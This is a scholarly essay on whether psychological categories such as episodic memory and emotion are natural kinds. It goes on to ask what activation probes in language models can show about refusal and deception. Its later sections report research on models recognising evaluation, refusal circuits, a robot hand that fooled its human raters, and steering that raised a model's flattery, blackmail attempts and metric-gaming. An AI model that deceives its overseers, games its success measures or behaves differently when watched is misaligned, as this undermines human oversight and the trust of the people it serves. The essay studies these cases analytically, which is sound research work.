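Khalidi (2017) goes further in *Crosscutting psycho-neural taxonomies* and denies that a psychological category must match a neural structure to be valid. The paper begins with an example from anatomy. Dolphins, cats and bats all have forelimbs with similarly arranged bones, inherited from a common ancestor, but dolphins swim with them, cats walk on them and bats fly with them. Insects also fly, but their wings have a quite different structure. "Forelimb" and "organ of flight" are both useful categories to a biologist, and neither contains the other. Khalidi says that such categories "crosscut".

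He argues that the same thing happens with memory. When people study a list of words that includes "bed", "rest" and "awake", many later report that "sleep" was on the list when it wasn't. Two people might also both report "awake", one because the word left a trace in memory and the other because it fits the theme. Their answers are the same and their states of mind may feel the same, but only the first person is remembering the word, because only that answer came from a memory trace. Psychologists can't directly observe where an answer came from, so they use accuracy over many trials as a substitute.

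More generally, Khalidi thinks that psychologists often classify mental states by their history or their relation to the environment. Neuroscientists usually classify brain states by location, structure and activity, or by connections within the brain. If so, more detailed brain scans won't make the two sets of categories match, because scans don't record the history that psychologists care about.

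The philosopher Zina Ward doubts that episodic memory as a whole is defined by history. Ward argues in *The Individuation of Cognitive Kinds* that a category depends on history only if a different history, with everything in the head the same, would change whether a state belongs to it. But Khalidi counts false memories as episodic memories, even those with no link to a past event. He replies that a state is an episodic memory because the capacity for episodic memory produced it, and a memory of a tenth birthday because it bears a trace of that event. Ward answers that a neuroscientist could likewise classify a rhythm of neural firing by the part of the brain where it started, which makes the contrast with neuroscience hard to maintain. Ward seems right about the broad category, but the narrower distinction between remembering a word and guessing it still depends on history.

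Figdor (2023), in *Muhammad Ali Khalidi's Cognitive Ontology*, disputes the other half of the contrast. Biologists classify human brains partly by ancestry, as a type of primate brain, and differences in development and environment help to distinguish the brains of different populations. So although Figdor expects many-to-many mappings, a difference in how the two sciences classify can't, in Figdor's view, explain them. Replying to a similar point from Ward, Khalidi argues that the relevant histories differ, because the pressures that favoured a capacity to remember events were not the same as those that shaped the hippocampus.

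Some neuroscientists already classify by causal history, as Khalidi says psychologists do. Rugg and Renoult (2025), writing about the cognitive neuroscience of memory, hold that a representation counts as a memory only if it is causally connected to a past event. By 2017, researchers could tag the neurons that were active while an animal learned something and later reactivate them with light, which made animals show fear in a place where nothing bad had happened to them. Khalidi accepted that year that such techniques might lead neuroscientists to classify memory traces by origin, which would bring their categories closer to those of psychology. His claim is therefore about how the two sciences classify now, and future methods could overturn it.

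Even if psychologists can ignore anatomy, they may not be able to ignore the steps the mind uses. Khalidi places cognition at what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns what a system computes and why, as distinct from the steps and representations it uses and the physical parts that carry them out. Weiskopf (2024), in *Computation as the Boundary of the Cognitive*, objects that a description of inputs and outputs contains no processes, so on Khalidi's view no process would be strictly cognitive. Yet psychologists spend much of their time arguing about processes. People learning a category, for instance, may begin with an average of the examples and later switch to memorising individual ones. Weiskopf's position seems more plausible. If it is right, a psychological category could fail to match the steps involved even if nobody expected it to match a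 brain region.

### When to revise a psychological category

Remembering the past and imagining the future are a disputed case. Some psychologists and neuroscientists attribute both to a single system, partly because brain scans show similar activity for each. Khalidi suggests that the scans could equally reflect several faculties that share the same neural resources. In *What’s (episodic) memory good for anyway?*, the philosopher Javier Gomez-Lavin responds that Khalidi must then explain what evidence would count decisively against treating episodic memory as a separate faculty.

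Researchers have not agreed on an answer, but the debate suggests which findings should count most. Shared brain activity is a weak reason to merge two categories, since most regions take part in many functions. Activity spread over several regions is also a weak reason to split one category. Evidence from patients is stronger. If brain damage can remove one ability and spare another, treating the two as a single faculty will lead to wrong predictions about those patients. A proposed replacement should also predict results beyond those used to build it, as Beam's team and Quah and colleagues tried to show theirs did. It should still let psychologists draw the distinctions they need, such as between remembering a word and guessing it.

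On this evidence, the category of episodic memory seems more likely to be revised than abandoned. In *Eliminating episodic memory*, Andonovski and colleagues (2024) are fairly optimistic that some processes are specialised for episodic memory, and they sketch revised versions of the category that take the newer findings into account. The case for merging episodic memory with imagination would be much stronger if damage that impaired one always impaired the other, and if a theory of the combined system predicted people's memory errors better than a theory of memory alone.

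## Are emotions natural kinds?

Psychologists have probably tested everyday emotion categories more thoroughly than any other folk-psychological categories. Nearly everyone thinks they can recognise anger. Many researchers have assumed that it has its own cause in the brain and its own effects on the body, and they have spent decades looking for both.

The dispute covers two claims that people often confuse. One is that a particular emotion, such as fear, is a natural kind. The other is that emotion in general is a natural kind, with fear and anger as sub-kinds. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other.

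### Basic emotions

Basic-emotion theorists, most famously Paul Ekman, hold that people inherit a small set of emotions, usually including anger, fear, disgust, sadness and happiness. In a common version of the theory, each emotion has an "affect program", a mechanism that coordinates changes in the face, heart and other parts of the body.

If fear works like this, its effects should tend to occur together, be similar from one episode to the next, and differ from the effects of anger. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compares this pattern to a fingerprint. Prints from one finger vary with pressure and sweat but still identify one person. The theory likewise allows for some variation, such as when someone hides a scowl out of politeness or a film clip is too dull to cause fear.

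### Barrett's case against them

In *Are Emotions Natural Kinds?*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett (2006) argued that the evidence didn't support this picture. She began with the prediction that the effects of an emotion occur together. Studies that measured several effects at once found that they were modestly correlated, uncorrelated or sometimes negatively correlated. The strongest correlations were usually between people's facial movements and the feelings they reported. One study found effect sizes of 0.34 to 0.52 for anger and sadness, and another found about 0.73 for amusement and sadness. The figures were higher, from 0.76 to 0.90, for the broader properties of how pleasant and how intense a feeling was.

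Weak links don't refute the theory, because one mechanism could produce different effects on different occasions. The same mechanism might produce anger in a driver who shakes a fist and an executive who seethes in silence. So Barrett then examined the evidence for the mechanisms themselves. Two reviews of brain scans, drawing on largely the same studies, agreed most closely about fear and the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, but one found increased activity there in 60% of fear studies and the other in fewer than 40%. For anger, one review found no characteristic region, while the other found that over 80% of studies showed activity in the same part of the frontal lobe.

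Barrett acknowledged that the best evidence that emotions are natural kinds came from studies of faces. In a pooled analysis, people correctly labelled an average of 58% of emotional faces from other cultures, well above chance, and 79% of happy ones. But many of these studies used posed faces and a short list of labels, both of which raise agreement. Barrett also thought researchers needed to explain why people see anger so easily when instruments can't detect it.

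Barrett set out to collect evidence against basic emotions, and described the overall evidence as inconclusive at best. Barrett also used a stricter standard than Boyd's, on which a cluster is projectible only if researchers reliably observe it in every instance of a kind. Weak correlations are therefore still a problem, but a less serious one, for someone who thinks fear is a homeostatic property cluster.

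### How an emotion could be constructed

Barrett's alternative is a form of constructionism, the view that emotions are assembled from general-purpose ingredients and a learned concept. Suppose someone is waiting for a job interview with a pounding heart. According to Lindquist, Wager and colleagues, in *The brain basis of emotion* (2012), a paper that Barrett co-wrote, this becomes fear through several interacting processes:

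- The brain represents the state of the body, which the person may feel as unpleasant and agitated. Constructionists call this "core affect".
- The brain uses past experience to interpret that state in its present setting. The same pounding heart could become fear, excitement or a symptom of too much coffee.
- Emotion words help the person treat this episode as the same sort of thing as being chased by a dog, although the two have little in common physically.
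- Attention favours some sensations and memories over others, often without any deliberate effort.

None of these processes is specific to fear, or even to emotion, since they also contribute to remembering and perceiving. Evolution may have shaped all of them without producing a separate mechanism for fear. Barrett accepts that people feel afraid, but thinks that fear may be something psychologists need to explain, rather than the reason a person ran.

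### What the brain scans show

Lindquist and colleagues tested the two views on brain-imaging studies published from 1990 to 2007. They looked for regions active more often in studies of one emotion than in studies of the others, counting activity within 10 millimetres of a given point. They analysed feeling an emotion separately from seeing it in someone else. The popular hypotheses tied fear to the amygdala, disgust to the insula, anger to the orbitofrontal cortex and sadness to the anterior cingulate cortex.

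Some regions responded more often to one emotion than to others, but none was specific to one emotion, since every region active for one was also active for at least one other. This is strong evidence against each emotion having its own region, but much weaker evidence against emotions being natural kinds, since the hippocampus isn't specific to memory either. Some basic-emotion theorists also propose networks instead of single regions, and Lindquist and colleagues focused on single regions because researchers had tested that hypothesis most often.

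### What the body shows

Siegel and colleagues, again including Barrett, looked for signatures in the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate, sweating and other largely automatic functions. They pooled about 200 laboratory studies in which researchers tried to induce an emotion in healthy adults, for example with films or harassment. The pooled data included 739 measurements of change from a resting baseline, covering five emotions and a neutral condition.

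Emotions clearly affected the body, with the average response rising for 59.4% of the variables across the emotion categories. But the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Results for the same emotion also varied widely. For 54% of the effects, at least 30% of the variability came from differences between studies beyond sampling error. The method of inducing the emotion explained little of this variation.

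These results are strong evidence against a strong, uniform signature, though some of the variation may come from the labels. When two teams used similar tasks but called one "fear" and the other "anger", Siegel and colleagues generally kept each team's label. If a team had misnamed the emotion it induced, its results would make the categories look less distinct.

The data also provide less evidence about the constructionist alternative, under which bodily changes vary because they suit what the person is about to do. Freezing in anger, for example, places different demands on the heart than shouting does. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that few studies varied the situation in enough detail to test this.

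Not every pooled analysis has reached the same conclusion. Heather Lench and colleagues concluded in 2011 that emotions such as happiness and anxiety produce specific changes in thought, behaviour and physiology. Lindquist, Siegel and colleagues disputed this in *The hundred-year emotion war* (2013). One difficulty is that Lench's team combined the bodily measures into a single score, which can show that two emotions differ in the size of their effects but can't reveal a pattern across heart rate, sweating and breathing.

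### Why a successful classifier doesn't settle it

Averaging each bodily measure separately could miss a signature that lies in their combination. Philip Kragel and Kevin LaBar therefore trained a classifier on several measures at once. In 2013 they reported that it could distinguish emotions by patterns of bodily response when people listened to music and watched films, and they took this as support for distinct signatures. Several other teams have trained successful classifiers on bodily responses or brain scans.

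Siegel and colleagues reply that a pattern which separates two groups need not be present in any member of either. The average middle-class American family had 3.13 people in 2014, but no family has 3.13 members. A made-up example shows how this can happen with a classifier. Suppose a laboratory takes ten independent measurements in each episode, and each is raised in 60% of fear episodes and 40% of anger episodes. A program that counts the raised measurements, answers "fear" if there are more than five and guesses if there are exactly five will be right about 73% of the time. With 100 such measurements it will be right about 98% of the time. Yet the chance that a fear episode shows all ten raised measurements is only

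$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$$

With 100 measurements it is practically zero. The classifier works very well although almost no episode contains the full pattern it has learned.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats the learned pattern as the bodily state of fear. It doesn't rule out that fear is a kind, because the program in the example succeeds only if fear and anger differ. If a common cause explained the difference, Boyd could count fear as a kind even though each episode had only part of the cluster. The reply also makes the constructionist view harder to test, since Siegel and colleagues say the view is compatible with finding a distinctive average pattern and with finding none. Low variation within each emotion would count against it.

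A failure to replicate is more damaging. Kragel and LaBar used the same music, films and methods as an earlier study by Stephens and colleagues. Both teams could distinguish the emotions, but according to Siegel and colleagues, they found different patterns. If what a classifier learns about fear in one experiment doesn't hold in the next, fear isn't projectible in the way the signature view needs. But comparing patterns tests this only indirectly. If heart rate and breathing rise together, one classifier may use heart rate and another breathing to detect the same thing. Training a classifier on one team's recordings and testing it on the other's would be more informative.

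Another difficulty is that studies usually start with the everyday emotion categories. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (2020) explains that researchers typically choose films or music that separate these categories as clearly as possible. A program trained on the categories has to find some difference between the groups it was given, and can't show that the number of groups was wrong. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* (2022) used a less constrained method, in which bodily states could emerge at any point, whichever emotion a film clip was meant to produce. The states still appeared more in some emotion trials than in others, which is modest evidence of some bodily differences between emotions. But the volunteers were all healthy older adults, and they saw the clips in the same order, so tiredness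 could have contributed.

### One word for several kinds

The philosopher Paul Griffiths accepts that some emotions are natural kinds but denies that emotion in general is one. On his view, affect programs such as fear are real mechanisms that make their effects occur together. But people also use "emotion" for states such as guilt and envy, which depend much more on thought and may share little with affect programs. A psychologist who learns something about one group has no good reason to expect it to be true of the other, so Griffiths proposed dropping the general term from psychology.

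Louis Charland replied that all emotions are felt evaluations, which represent things as good or bad for the creature that has the emotion. Griffiths answered that this category is too broad to be very useful. Taylor (2018), in *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds*, thinks the disagreement has no determinate answer, because Boyd's account requires the members of a kind to share many properties but doesn't specify how many or how detailed they must be.

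Taylor suggests looking at how researchers use the categories, and gives the example of experiments on lambs. The broad idea that animals with emotions evaluate their surroundings gives researchers a reason to study lambs, but the predictions they test depend on narrower categories. A lamb that detects something sudden should startle and its heart should speed up, while one that detects something new should turn towards it. This seems to favour Griffiths in practice, because "emotion" is a useful heading for a research programme but most of the predictions come from the narrower categories.

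The philosopher Andrea Scarantino, in *Core Affect Natural Affective Kinds*, accepts Barrett's conclusion that everyday emotions are not natural kinds but argues that core affect isn't one either. Scarantino thinks both need to be split into groups that support reliable inference. A sudden fear of a snake and a month of worrying about losing a job might then belong to different kinds, even though people call both "fear". Scarantino and Griffiths, in *Don't Give Up on Basic Emotions*, argue that basic-emotion theory can be restated so that experiments can decide between it and its critics' views. If the restated theory covers only some of the episodes that people call "fear", variation across all of them doesn't refute it.

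### Fear as a function

Functionalists such as the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs reply differently, by defining an emotion by what it does. Fear, roughly, is a state that threats cause and that changes attention, memory and behaviour in ways that help an animal deal with the threat. On this definition, we should expect the same emotion to produce different behaviour and bodily responses in different situations. A mouse may freeze when a predator is far away and run when it is close, with different effects on its heart, and still be in the same functional state.

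Siegel and colleagues list work by Adolphs and David Anderson among the classical theories, but a functional definition of emotion doesn't require a bodily fingerprint. Such a definition is closer to constructionism than that grouping suggests, since Siegel and colleagues also think varied episodes of an emotion can serve a common goal. The two views differ on whether an emotion requires someone to apply a concept. Adolphs thinks a mouse can be afraid without having a concept of fear, and he treats the human concept as a separate thing to study, whereas Barrett thinks a person's categorisation turns a bodily state into an instance of fear.

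Joseph LeDoux, whose experiments on rats helped link the amygdala to fear, proposes reserving the word "fear" for the conscious experience. He argues that animals have "survival circuits" for tasks such as defence, feeding and keeping warm, and that the defensive ones can produce freezing without any feeling. Barrett likewise argues that finding the circuit for freezing isn't the same as finding the circuit for fear. Adolphs and LeDoux could agree on every fact about a rat's circuits and still disagree about whether the rat is afraid, at least until someone can establish what it feels.

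### Three possible verdicts

The debate over whether emotions are natural kinds remains unresolved. *The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory* (Gündem, Potočnik and colleagues, 2022) reported a neural basis shared across emotion categories, as constructionists expect. But *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation* (April 2025) still presents localised emotions and constructed ones as the two main hypotheses. Researchers have also found representations of emotion concepts in language models, but a system can represent a concept that does not pick out a natural kind.

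The positions in this dispute amount to three possible verdicts on any folk category. The first is that the category is a single natural kind, as Ekman holds for fear and Charland for emotion. Findings should then carry over to new cases throughout the category, with some exceptions. A functionalist can reach this verdict even if the underlying mechanisms differ from case to case.

The second is that the category contains several kinds, as Griffiths says of emotion and Scarantino of fear. Then findings should carry over within each kind but not between kinds, and researchers should be able to predict where they will fail to carry over. Without such predictions, anyone could defend a category by inventing a new sub-kind after each disappointing experiment.

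The third is that the category is a constructed grouping, whose members belong together because people apply a concept to them. Such a category may still support predictions. For example, someone who interprets a pounding heart as fear may be more likely to leave the building than someone who interprets it as excitement. But these predictions depend on the concept, so they may not hold for people who have learned different concepts, or for animals that have none.

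The second verdict looks the most plausible for emotion in general. For fear, the evidence rules out a uniform signature, but fear could still be a functional kind or a family of narrower kinds. Most of the experiments tested whether fear differs from anger on average, and such a difference is compatible with all three verdicts. To choose between the verdicts, researchers would need to find out which discoveries about one sort of fear also hold for another.

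## What can measurements inside a language model show about a category?

Researchers who study language models have much better data than researchers who study emotion, because they can record every activation and change one thing at a time. Even so, these data don't directly settle whether deception or refusal is a natural kind. A successful probe for a category doesn't guarantee that the category exists in the model. Two categories with different directions may still be produced by the same mechanism. And if a probe trained on one form of deception fails on another, the two forms may still have something in common.

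### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) looked for directions in Gemma 2 9B's activations that separate harmful requests from ordinary questions. They used ten prompts of each kind, and each activation was a list of 3,584 numbers. They point out that with so few prompts and so many numbers per activation, any linear classifier will separate the two groups perfectly. They therefore used the classifier only to suggest directions for further tests.

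The reason is easiest to see in two dimensions. However someone labels three points on a sheet of paper, a straight line can separate the labels, provided the points don't all lie on one line. With four points this can fail, since no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. Each extra dimension allows one more point. A linear classifier for the 20 prompts needs weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

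$$w \cdot x_i + b = y_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 20$$

where $x_i$ is the activation for a prompt and $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for an ordinary one. These are 20 equations with 3,585 unknowns. They have a solution for any set of labels if the points are in general position, which means that they don't line up in some special way. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten of the 20 prompts to call "harmful", and a perfect classifier exists for every one of them.

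In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) gave nine open models 24 prompts about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen Square, and 24 matched prompts about other subjects. Probes separated the two groups perfectly at every layer he examined. But probes also separated food from technology perfectly, and in one model they usually fit randomly shuffled labels just as well. The difference between true and shuffled labels appeared only on prompts held out of training. On those prompts, probes trained on the true labels were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, while probes trained on shuffled labels were right about half the time.

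A linear classifier can often fit its training examples perfectly, and small samples make this problem worse. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested six datasets at 28 layers each and found that a perfect fit was possible in 152 of the 168 cases.

Held-out data and shuffled labels are basic controls for a probe. A third control replaces the probe's direction with a random one. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which concerns whether models recognise that someone is testing them, random directions had an AUROC close to 0.5, which is chance, at every layer of six models. But not every random control performs at chance. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that randomly compressing an activation to 64 numbers preserves some of its information, so a probe may still do well on the result.

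A control also has to go through the same selection steps as the real probe. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) re-examines published scores for evaluation awareness in four models. Each score was the largest distance between AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, so a meaningless direction had many chances to score high by luck. When Noël randomly swapped the labels within pairs of training prompts, the resulting directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

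None of these controls helps if the two sets of examples also differ in some irrelevant way. Noël found that a program could separate the "testing" prompts from the "deployment" prompts with an AUROC of 0.993 by counting words, without using a language model. Most of the test prompts were multiple-choice questions, so words like "choices" identified them. Word counts worked equally well on a widely used set of harmful and harmless prompts. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching prompts closely. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) pairs a request for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation with the same request about heirloom tomatoes.

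Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is available, and the model may not use it. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) identified directions for eight emotions in two small Qwen models. A classifier given only a tweet's scores on these directions could tell positive tweets from negative ones about 90% of the time. The researchers then removed activity along the emotion directions and, for comparison, made an equally large change along random directions. Removing the emotion activity lowered the models' accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than the random change did. On sentences from film reviews, the extra drop was under 0.7 points and not statistically significant. Either the models made little use of this information or enough of it remained elsewhere in them.

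### What a difference between directions shows

A direction is a difference between two averages, so it depends on the comparison set as well as on the category. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are the average activations for two kinds of refused request, and $n$ is the average for a set of harmless prompts. In an idealised case where the three have nothing to do with one another, they are at right angles and have the same length $s$. The cosine similarity of the two refusal directions is then

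$$\frac{(a-n)\cdot(b-n)}{\lVert a-n\rVert\,\lVert b-n\rVert} = \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{2}\,s \times \sqrt{2}\,s} = 0.5$$

The two directions look related only because both start from $n$. The same arithmetic gives a similarity of 0.5 when a single category is measured against two unrelated comparison sets. So we can't tell from a similarity of 0.5 alone whether two directions come from unrelated categories or from the same one.

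Joad and colleagues computed ten of their eleven directions using the same pool of harmless prompts, so the typical similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 between the directions may overstate what the categories share. They also found that refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of incomplete or impossible requests, which the shared pool is less likely to explain.

Wording can make measurements of the same category differ. Noël put identical tasks inside different introductions, some announcing a test and others suggesting ordinary use. Two directions built with the same introductions but different tasks had a similarity of 0.9995. With different introductions, the similarity fell to 0.37, lower than the typical similarity between two kinds of refusal. The choice of introduction could also reverse a conclusion about whether evaluation awareness rises or falls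 with model size.

Khindkar and Povarova had one direction for harmful requests and another for questions about the model itself, such as what its hidden instructions say. They had measured both against ordinary questions. To try to rule out an effect of that comparison set, they trained a classifier to separate the two kinds of refused request directly, and it was always right on held-out prompts. But the two kinds differ in topic, and a classifier can also separate prompts about food from prompts about technology, so the result shows that the model distinguishes the requests but doesn't show that it has two ways of refusing them.

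Distinct directions can also feed a single later process, as a smoke detector and a wall button can set off the same siren. Joad and colleagues found that adding any of their directions increased the model's refusals in nearly the same way, as we would expect if the directions fed a shared process. Khindkar and Povarova looked for where the routes might join by removing SAE features at three depths. At layer 20, removing the features tied to harmful requests mainly affected refusals of those requests. At layer 31, removing such features also made the model more willing to answer questions about itself. They favour two separate circuits, because the two sets of features had different effects at different depths. But two routes that join late seem to explain the overlap at layer 31 at least as well, and 10 to 20 prompts per category are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

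### What a failure to transfer shows

A probe learns whatever best separates its training examples, which may not be what they share with other cases. Suppose two numbers describe each activation. One is a factor common to all lies, and the other is a quirk of the dataset, such as a formal tone. In a game, lies exceed honest answers by 1 on the common factor and by 3 on the quirk. In a second dataset, lies again exceed honest answers by 1 on the common factor, but fall below them by 3 on the quirk. The direction from the game is (1, 3), and on the second dataset it gives the average lie a score that differs from the average honest answer's by

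$$1 \times 1 + 3 \times (-3) = -8$$

The probe does worse than guessing even though both datasets contain the common factor. Something similar might explain why the probe Natarajan and colleagues tested did so badly on MASK. In the made-up example, averaging the directions from the two datasets gives (1, 0), which works on both.

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) makes the inference that this example undermines. It trains a probe to detect when a model has invented one part of a citation, such as the author, and then tests the probe on the other parts, such as the year. If the probe scores near chance, the paper concludes that each part's signal occupies a distinct subspace. Such a score does show that the learned direction does not work on the other parts. But names and years are very different text, so the probe could have learned something specific to names and missed a weaker signal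 common to both.

The common factor might also appear at another layer or token, or in a form that no linear probe can read. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model has trained on its test questions, makes the general point that a negative probe result is weak evidence of absence. The evidence is stronger if researchers train probes on many forms of a category, test them on a form they left out, and find that they still fail across layers and types of probe. In Frank's version of this test, probes trained on five political topics classified a sixth with an average accuracy of 94% to 100%, although he chose the best layer after seeing the results and some topics had only two test prompts.

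### Representing deception and deceiving

A model that writes an honest summary of a fraud trial still has to represent who deceived whom, so an internal state that represents deception can be active when the model isn't deceiving anyone. Williams and colleagues distinguish the "vehicle" of a representation, the internal state itself, from its content, what the state is about. They also distinguish a proposition from a system's attitude towards it, since believing that a house is on fire differs from intending to set it on fire. A probe might find a vehicle whose content is deception, but on the standard definition the model deceives only if it also has something that works like an intention to mislead.

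The problem of reverse inference is even harder here, because a model trained on human text should learn the concept of deception even if its own misleading outputs have a dozen unrelated causes. Keeping track of who is lying helps it predict what people in novels and court reports will say next. Finding a direction for deception is therefore only weak evidence that the model's deceptive behaviour is a natural kind, since we would be almost as likely to find one if that behaviour were a mixture.

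Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied emotion concepts inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) describes their method. The researchers had Claude write 205,200 short stories, each depicting one of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations for each emotion, subtracted the average for all of them, and removed the main patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral dialogues. This gave a direction for each emotion. The directions varied most along a line from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and their positions on it correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness.

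Zare (2026) reports in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that steering Claude's emotion representations also changed how often it flattered users, attempted blackmail or gamed the measure of success on a task. The model represented the present speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's, and the present-speaker directions overlapped with those derived from stories about other people.

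This overlap has at least two explanations. Claude may write its own part in a conversation much as it writes a character's, using the same human concepts, or it may have emotion-like states of its own that reuse those directions. Sofroniew and colleagues call their finding "functional emotions" and don't infer that the model feels anything. Zare points out that steering doesn't show which explanation is right, because changing a concept the model uses to predict text will affect the text. Better evidence of emotion-like states would be internal structure that tracks the system's own history and circumstances and that human emotion concepts could not fully explain.

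Hollowell repeated the representation part of the study on a version of Gemma 2 27B that had not been trained as an assistant. The largest component accounted for 26.7% of the variation between emotions, compared with about 27% in Claude, and correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.72. The second component matched ratings of arousal, or how activated a person feels, about as well as in Claude. But this match depended on the layer and on using all 171 emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated. When he sorted the emotions into ten families, the cores of the joy, anger and fear families were stable between runs, but about a third of the assignments changed.

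These results favour the view that the structure comes largely from human writing. The model had no assistant character that could have emotions, and much of the structure was already present in its stored representations of individual words, before any layer had processed a story. However, Hollowell did no steering, so the replication does not show whether these directions affect Gemma's behaviour.

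For deception, a more informative experiment would have a model write the same false sentence twice, once as a line for a liar in a story and once as an answer to a user who trusts the model. If an internal state were present only in the second case, and removing it made the model answer honestly, that state would be a much better candidate for deception than a direction active in both cases.

### Ranking the evidence

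Frank ranks evidence from probes in four levels: separating the training examples, succeeding on held-out ones, changing the model's behaviour through intervention, and analysing how interventions fail. A slightly different ranking is more useful for judging whether a category is a natural kind.

Decoding a category from a model's activations is the weakest evidence, even when it works on held-out examples. A probe can succeed because of the examples' wording, because the model represents the concept, or because of information that the model never uses.

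Transfer is better evidence because it tests projectibility directly. It is most convincing when the new cases differ from the old ones in topic, format and source, so that a shared quirk can't explain the transfer.

A selective intervention shows that something inside the model matters to one behaviour and not to others. When Khindkar and Povarova removed 250 features tied to harmful requests, the model's refusal rate for those requests fell from 100% to 55%, while it still refused every question about itself. Removing features tied to questions about itself cut refusals of those questions to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. Removing random features had no such effect. The fall to 35% overstates the change, because many formal refusals became polite evasions instead of answers. Interventions can also damage something other than their target. When Frank removed the direction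 for politically sensitive content from four models, three gave accurate answers, but the fourth often described the wrong historical events.

The strongest evidence would be a shared cause. Researchers would have to trace different forms of the behaviour to the same internal process, show that disabling it disrupts all of them, and use it to predict cases they had not examined. They would also need to test behaviour. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that matching directions or circuits to everyday psychological categories is too fragile without severe tests of behaviour in many contexts. Joad and colleagues found that many kinds of refusal share a core of SAE features, which could be the shared cause. But features can be active in every refusal without causing any of them, for example if they only affect the wording of the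 apology.

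## Does the definition of deception pick out one kind of behaviour?

Researchers have to decide what counts as deception before they can look for a cause that all deception shares. Biologists apply the word to fireflies, many philosophers reserve it for creatures with intentions, and AI researchers have applied it to poker programs, flattering chatbots and models that repeat popular myths. Some of these uses are much more likely than others to pick out behaviour with a common cause.

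### Four definitions

One dictionary definition of deceiving is causing someone to believe something false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* explains why many philosophers find this too broad. If Steffi wrongly thinks there is no talk on Friday and tells Paul, who believes her, she has deceived him by this definition, although she only made a mistake. The traditional definition therefore requires the deceiver to cause the false belief intentionally, while knowing or believing that it is false.

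The traditional definition excludes most animals. Some female fireflies copy the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. Biologists usually call this deception because the signal misleads the receiver, benefits the sender and harms the receiver. *Deception* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2017) drops the conditions about benefit and harm, partly because some white lies help the listener and disadvantage the liar. On its account, a trait or act is deceptive if it misinforms someone and has the function of doing so, where its function is the effect that explains why it exists. This separates deception from error. A monkey that gives an alarm call because it wrongly thinks a predator is near misinforms its group but does not deceive it, since alarm calls exist because they are right often enough.

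Training can preserve deceptive behaviour in AI systems, as natural selection does in animals. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated robot hand that researchers tried to train to grasp a ball, using the approval of people watching through a camera. The hand instead learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to be holding the ball. Training preserved this behaviour because it fooled the reviewers, so it meets the functional definition, even though the system didn't need to know that anyone was watching.

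Park and colleagues define deception more broadly still, as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. They wrote this definition for assessing risk, and it doesn't require an AI system to have beliefs or goals. They apply it to models that repeat common misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, because these models learned to predict text rather than to be accurate. A later survey with the same title, *AI Deception* (2025), also leaves intention out of its definition, but it requires that the deceived person's actions benefit the AI system.

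In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann tries to keep the structure of the traditional definition without requiring a human-like mind. The paper replaces beliefs and desires with "g-beliefs" and "g-desires". Together, these states produce behaviour that tends to bring about what the system g-desires if what it g-believes is true. They must also be separable, so that changing either one can change the behaviour. Even a thermostat qualifies, because it combines a measured temperature with a target, and someone can change the target without changing the measurement.

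A system strategically deceives someone, on this definition, if three conditions hold:

- Its behaviour causes the other party to g-believe something false, or prevents them from coming to g-believe the truth.
- The system g-believes the truth.
- It behaves this way because it g-desires the other party's error and g-believes that the behaviour will produce it.

A thermostat can't meet these conditions, because it has no states about what anyone else believes.

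### Four cases

| Case | Traditional definition | Functional definition | Risk-oriented definition | Thormann's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bird mistakes a stick insect for a twig | No | Yes | Yes, if it extends to animals | No |
| A poker program bluffs | Only if the program has beliefs and intentions | Yes, if training favoured bluffs because they mislead | Yes | Only if the program tracks what its opponents believe |
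| A model repeats a misconception it has absorbed | No | No, unless training favoured the error because it misled people | Yes | No |
| A model denies a trade it made, and its manager believes it | Only if the model has beliefs and intentions | Depends on why training produced the denial | Yes, if the denial is part of a pattern | Only if the model denies the trade because of what the manager will then believe |

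The definitions don't all give a clear yes to any of the four cases. Even the poker bluff is less straightforward than it looks. Suppose a program has a strong hand half the time, always bets on strong hands and also bets on half of its weak ones. An opponent who knows this and sees a bet should put the chance of a strong hand at

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.25} = \frac{2}{3}$$

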